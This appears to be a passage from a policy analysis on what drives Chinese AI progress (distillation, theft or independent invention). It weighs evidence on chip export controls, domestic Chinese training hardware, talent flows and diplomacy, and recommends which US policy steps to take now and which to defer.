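Admissions against a speaker's own interest, such as Huang's on smuggling, also count for more. His claims about Huawei carry less weight because he was the only witness at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing *Protecting America's AI Advantage*, with no rival expert there to challenge them.

Witnesses also draw on the same few sources. Toner, Mahmood, Chan and Lohn all cite Anthropic's report on distillation, and if Anthropic has overstated the problem, all four have repeated the error. A witness's first-hand knowledge is more useful. Toner, for example, says she learned from private conversations that AI companies' lawyers advise them to limit how much they tell one another about attacks, for fear of antitrust liability. Congress could act on this information whatever it believes about the causes of Chinese progress.

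## Observations that would change the mix

The experts who advised Congress disagree partly about facts that the next year or two may settle, such as how soon Chinese developers can reinvent a method and whether they can do without American chips. Some events would help explain Chinese progress, while others would change the value of a policy but reveal little about the causes of that progress. It is best to decide beforehand what each event would mean, because someone who already favours a policy can find support for it in almost any new Chinese model.

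| Event | Who could see it | How soon | What it favours | Change in effort | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese model matches a US ability that nobody published or sold | The US developer and government testers | At any time | Theft or invention | Less on customer checks; more on insider security until investigators rule out theft | A hint in an announcement, or a similar model on sale |
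| The gap widens after a lasting cut in access to US models | Anyone who tests models | One model generation | Distillation | More on customer checks | Stored answers; US companies holding models back |
| A Chinese method appears before its US equivalent | Anyone, for published work; US companies, for their own secrets | At any time | Invention | More on recruitment, less on guarding ordinary methods | Theft from a company that never published |
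| A leading Chinese model trains only on Chinese chips | The developer and chipmaker; outsiders in part | 2027 | Less dependence on American chips | From chip sales to chipmaking machines and memory | Hidden Nvidia chips; foreign parts |
| The gap widens after the remote-access rule | Anyone who tests models; BIS, for licences | Summer 2027 or later | American chips | More on enforcement | Other changes at the same time |
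| Investigators prove that a model uses a stolen method | The victim, investigators and courts | Years | Theft | Strict protection for the few most valuable methods | A published source that both companies used |
| More top graduates stay in China | Universities and visa offices | Every autumn | More invention in future | More on visas, if visas are the obstacle | Gaps in career databases |
| An agreement survives a serious dispute | Both governments | From early 2027 | None of the explanations | More on diplomacy | An agreement that costs neither side anything |

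### Telling copying from invention

If a Chinese developer soon matched an American AI capability that nobody had sold or mentioned in public, it would probably have stolen the method or found it independently. Only the American company and any government testers it had given access could recognise the match.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview is an imperfect test, because Anthropic announced it and sells the similar Fable 5. scaling01 projects, with 90% confidence, that Chinese models will reach Mythos Preview's overall score between 28 December 2026 and 18 June 2027, so a match in that period would only continue the existing trend. A match in hacking, which Fable 5's safeguards restrict, would be more informative, but Kimi K3 was still far behind. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports Alibaba's claim that Qwen4-Max, released on 16 November 2026,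 beats Claude Fable 5.1 at coding. That doesn't qualify either, because Fable 5.1 was already on sale.

A lasting cut in access to American models would test distillation more directly. If the earlier estimates of distillation's value are right, the gap should widen by up to about six months once Chinese companies have to train new models without it. The June 2026 order kept Fable 5 off the market for about three weeks at most, which is too short to show the effect. The cut would also have to cover every strong American model, because distillers can switch suppliers within a day. Even then, they could use stored answers or distil a Chinese model that had already learned from Claude. Measuring individual skills as well as the overall gap would therefore help. The cut should do the most harm to skills that are visible in a model's answers and the least to skills that a model learns through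 its own trial and error.

Anyone can compare the dates of published methods. DeepSeek has published a form of sparse attention, in which a model consults only the most relevant earlier words of a long text. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (August 2026) tests a variant of it on two of Meituan's models. China Telecom's *TeleChat to Xing4* (November 2026) combines DeepSeek's method with one from Z.ai that reuses the selection in several layers of the model. In a simulation of Huawei's chips, DeepSeek's method let the model process long prompts 2.67 times as fast, and the two methods together 4.68 times as fast. Chinese companies evidently build on one another's published work, but this doesn't show that they were first, since American companies may use similar methods without saying so.

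Some Chinese engineering probably has no American original. Huawei's Ascend 910C chip is good at multiplying large tables of numbers and weaker at other operations, so China Telecom gave its model 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, and training ran about 10% faster. An American company that trains on Nvidia chips has no reason to adapt its models to the Ascend 910C. As Chinese developers move to domestic chips, they will have to do more of this work themselves, and stolen methods that depend on Nvidia's hardware will be less useful to them.

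Proving that a Chinese model uses a stolen method would take much longer. In the Linwei Ding case, 44 months passed between the first upload and the verdict. When a developer releases a model's weights, the lab whose method was stolen can check them for its own arbitrary choices. Labs could make copying easier to recognise by planting odd but harmless settings in internal documents, much as mapmakers have added streets that don't exist. A lab that finds evidence of theft might still keep quiet, because proving it in court could mean revealing the secret.

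### How two observations change the odds

The following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose that, before any new evidence, distillation, stolen secrets and independent invention are equally likely to be the main source of one Chinese AI ability. Bayes' rule updates these probabilities by multiplying each one by how likely the new evidence would be if that explanation were true, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

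The first observation is that a Chinese model matches an unreleased American one. The second is that the Chinese method is different and came first.

| Explanation | Start | Likelihood of the match | After the match | Likelihood of a different, earlier method | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 33% | 0.1 | 10% | 0.2 | 6% |
| Stolen secrets | 33% | 0.4 | 40% | 0.1 | 13% |
| Independent invention | 33% | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 81% |

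The match nearly rules out distillation, but it barely helps distinguish theft from invention because either could produce it. The second observation helps more because it is five times as likely under invention as under theft.

These results depend on the starting odds and on how easily a thief could disguise the method. Someone who began by thinking theft three times as likely as either alternative would end up at 5% for distillation, 31% for theft and 64% for invention. Someone who started with equal odds but raised theft's second likelihood from 0.1 to 0.3, because they thought a disguise fairly easy, would get the same answer.

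A rare piece of evidence can outweigh all of this. Suppose that, after the match, the American company finds its own arbitrary settings in the Chinese model, and that the likelihood of this finding is 0.6 under theft and 0.01 under either distillation or invention. The probability of theft then rises from 40% to about 98%.

The probabilities can also help decide whether to adopt strict security. In the earlier examples, delaying every secret by six months added 2.4 months to the American lead, while a 10% slowdown in American research shortened it by about half a month a year if Chinese developers mostly invented their own methods. Suppose strict security has both effects, and this one ability is typical of Chinese progress. After the match, the expected gain is about 1 month (40% × 2.4) and the expected loss is a quarter of a month a year (50% × 0.5), so strict security is worthwhile for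 nearly four years. After both observations, the expected gain is only 0.3 months and the expected loss is 0.4 months a year, so the loss exceeds the gain within the first year.

One ability may not be typical, and all three explanations can be true of the same model. So an 81% chance that a company invented one method doesn't mean that invention accounts for 81% of Chinese progress.

### Training on Chinese chips alone

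Chinese chips used to be poor for training. MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* reports that in 2025 Huawei's chips crashed often and DeepSeek had considered the Ascend 910C inadequate for training. A year later, developers were using them for the less demanding stages of training. According to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, the Shenzhen government said that a Huawei-led team had post-trained the model on 1,000 of these chips. But Shen (2026), in the South China Morning Post's *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, reported that as of 17 June 2026 no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips.

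Meituan claimed to have done this 13 days later. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that the company trained LongCat-2.0, which also has 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 35 trillion tokens with over 50,000 Chinese chips. Meituan didn't name the supplier, but it was probably Huawei, because Meituan said it had used Huawei's software for communication between chips (Shen 2026, *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips*).

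Meituan's claim is plausible. Unemployment Labs, the group behind the study of Blackwell traces, found no sign of Nvidia chips in LongCat-2.0's weights. This isn't proof, because a developer can hide such signs. If one in five models trained on Nvidia chips had no readable trace, the lack of one in LongCat-2.0 would multiply the odds that Meituan's claim is true by five.

It is more doubtful that LongCat-2.0 is a leading model. By Meituan's own figures, it beat GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on two coding tests but trailed both on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. An independent score would be better evidence. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), published two weeks before LongCat-2.0 came out, gave GLM-5.2 a score of 51 and three other Chinese models 43 or 44. A score near 51 would have put LongCat-2.0 among the leaders at the time,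 but Kimi K3 has since raised the standard.

The training also seems to have needed a lot of hardware. By Feith's figures, Huawei's latest chips have an eighth to a fifth of the power of Nvidia's best. If Meituan's 50,000 chips were as good as Huawei's latest, they would equal 6,250 to 10,000 of Nvidia's best. Unemployment Labs estimates that DeepSeek needed 2,000 to 2,500 Nvidia Blackwells for V4-Pro, a model of the same size. The comparison is rough, because Meituan may have used more data or finished sooner.

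China Telecom's model is smaller, at 285 billion parameters, and used 8,192 Ascend 910C chips. VietTimes' *Trung Quốc huấn luyện mô hình AI 285 tỷ tham số* describes it as open-weight, but the company's paper lists only a related 29-billion-parameter model as released. The paper focuses on the system's speed, so it doesn't establish that the model is among China's best. China Telecom says it is now training models with around a trillion parameters on the same type of chip.

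Alibaba's next model should be a better test, because Alibaba is already a leading developer. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on 19 November that the company was training the next Qwen on chips from its own subsidiary T-Head, according to TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026). VietTimes adds that Alibaba expects most of its future models to use only domestic chips in both phases of training. Alibaba also has a financial interest in the claim, since T-Head recently filed to list its shares in Hong Kong. If Alibaba keeps the next Qwen's weights private, as it has with Qwen4-Max, outsiders won't be able to check them for traces of Nvidia chips.

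A leading model trained only on Chinese chips could still depend on other countries. Its developer might have used Nvidia chips for experiments or trained the model on Claude's answers. MERICS reports that Huawei stockpiled South Korean memory before export controls took effect, and mentions rumours that TSMC made some Huawei chips in violation of US rules. Controls on memory and chipmaking machines could therefore remain valuable after controls on finished chips lose much of their effect.

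Production volume matters as much as the success of one model. The Straits Times' September article *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports that DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips to run its models at a single data centre. That is more than a fifth of the 750,000 latest-generation chips that Huawei expected to make in 2026. Huawei also raised the 950DT's price by 60% and told customers that components were scarce, so Chinese supply probably still falls well short of demand. Washington should move effort away from controlling chip sales only if several leading Chinese developers train without American chips and can also get enough domestic chips to run experiments and serve customers.

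### What the remote-access rule can show

Chinese developers won't feel the full effect of the November rule immediately. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), which gives them until 17 February 2027. A large training run started after that date would take two or three months, followed by post-training and testing. The first models developed entirely under the rule should therefore appear in the summer of 2027. If a Chinese company matches Mythos Preview's score in March, that won't mean the rule has failed.

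Controls on chip sales take effect gradually because the chips a company already owns keep working long after new purchases stop. Suppose a developer's computing power would normally grow 2.5-fold a year and a control stops all its chip purchases. The developer would have 86% of the computing power it would otherwise have had after two months, 63% after six months and 40% after a year. A developer that rents its chips can lose them as soon as the lease ends, so controls on rental should take effect faster than controls on sales.

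The effect may also be too small to see at first. In the earlier model, removing a fifth of Chinese compute added one month to the American lead. But the estimate of how far Kimi K3 trailed American models had a 90% interval about four months wide, which corresponds to a standard error of about 1.2 months. To detect a change reliably, researchers would need roughly this many models from before the rule and as many from after it:

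models in each group = 2 × (2 × 1.2 / change in months)²

This gives 12 models in each group for a change of one month, but only two for a change of three months. Real differences between developers would raise both numbers.

The rule also coincided with other changes. A day after the Commerce Department issued it, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200 chips to China, and two days later Alibaba described its move to domestic chips. American companies may also withhold their strongest models, but comparing Chinese developers with their own earlier progress would avoid that problem. For example, Moonshot's trend line reaches an ECI score of about 169 in mid-July 2027, so a score of 165 then would put Moonshot a little over three months behind its trend.

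Analysts can partly separate the rule's effect from the effects of the other changes by comparing companies that rented many American chips with companies that rented few. If the heavy renters fall three months behind their trend and the light renters fall one month behind theirs, the rule probably accounts for about two months of the heavy renters' delay. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have progressed at similar rates. The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products an app shows its users, so it may affect ByteDance less than the company's use of foreign chips suggests.

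If renters can't find replacements and still keep up, that would be good evidence that Chinese developers can manage with fewer American chips, and the United States could put less effort into policing rentals. If they keep up because BIS has granted most licences or front companies have taken over the leases, the rule won't have been tested. Only BIS and the data centres will have the records to tell these cases apart.

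### Graduates and agreements

Changes in where top graduates go would affect future Chinese models more than present ones. A student who starts a doctorate in Beijing instead of at Stanford in 2027 might lead an important project in 2032. Universities and visa offices get new figures every autumn, so they could detect a change well before it affected models. The recent fall in AI researchers moving to the United States may be an early sign of such a change, if the records are accurate.

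If fewer Chinese students come to American universities, the right policy response depends on the reason. If universities admit as many as before but more of them fail to get visas, easier visas would help. If students turn down their places for better offers in China, the United States would need to offer more research money, computing power or job security. If Beijing stops them from leaving China, none of these measures would do much.

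An agreement that survived a dispute would make diplomacy more promising, though it would be almost no evidence of why Chinese models improve. Beijing and Washington have extended their trade truce only until about 10 January 2027, so a dispute could come soon. The remote-access rule was an easy test of the talks because neither government had a binding commitment on AI to break. A harder test would be whether Beijing used the planned incident channel to report an accident with a Chinese model during a tariff fight.

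### Hidden and staged evidence

Chinese companies have reasons to be selective about the evidence they reveal. A company that uses banned chips can hide the traces. Beijing has reason to publicise success with domestic chips, because it benefits if foreigners think export controls are useless. In December 2026, the state newspaper Global Times presented DeepSeek's release of software for running models on Huawei chips as proof that predictions of a collapse of Chinese AI were wrong. But the article, *DeepSeek teams up with Huawei*, is about running finished models, and Chinese developers find it harder to train new ones.

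American companies and officials can exaggerate too, so admissions that hurt the speaker's own interests are especially useful from either country. A report from Alibaba that training had taken twice as long on T-Head chips as on Nvidia's would be more believable than an announcement that training had gone smoothly.

### Steps to take now and steps to hold back

Some steps are worthwhile whatever explains Chinese progress. RAND's security levels 2 and 3, along with strong protection for model weights, slow companies down little and also keep criminals out. More BIS staff and better identification of data centres' customers would help enforce the chip rules, measure their effect and check any future agreement to limit computing power. Predictable visas for graduate students would bring in talent, while checks on the few people with access to the most valuable methods would limit the risk.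 Officials should also get the incident channel working, since an accident could happen at any time.

Gathering better evidence would also be inexpensive. American companies could let CAISI compare Chinese models with unreleased American ones several times a year. When they discover a method, they could also record the date without revealing the method by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text of a document describing it. A company could later show the document to an investigator, who would recalculate the code to confirm that the text existed when the hash was published. This would make it much easier to establish which country had a method first.

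Expensive or hard-to-reverse steps should wait for evidence. AI companies should apply RAND's fourth security level to all their research only if investigators prove that stolen methods are improving Chinese models, or if Chinese models repeatedly match unreleased American ones and theft looks more likely than independent invention. Washington shouldn't cut foreign customers off from American models without signs that distillation saves Chinese developers several months. Researchers could look for such signs by training an open Chinese model with and without Claude's answers and comparing the results. Selling Blackwell chips to China should wait until the effects of the November rule are visible. Binding limits on training should wait until a smaller agreement has survived a dispute and inspectors can count chips in both countries.

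Waiting also has drawbacks. The most secure facilities take so long to build that companies should design them before they know whether they will need them. If the next Qwen turns out to be among the best Chinese models and Alibaba really did train it on T-Head chips alone, Washington may not have long to get anything in return for a concession on chips.
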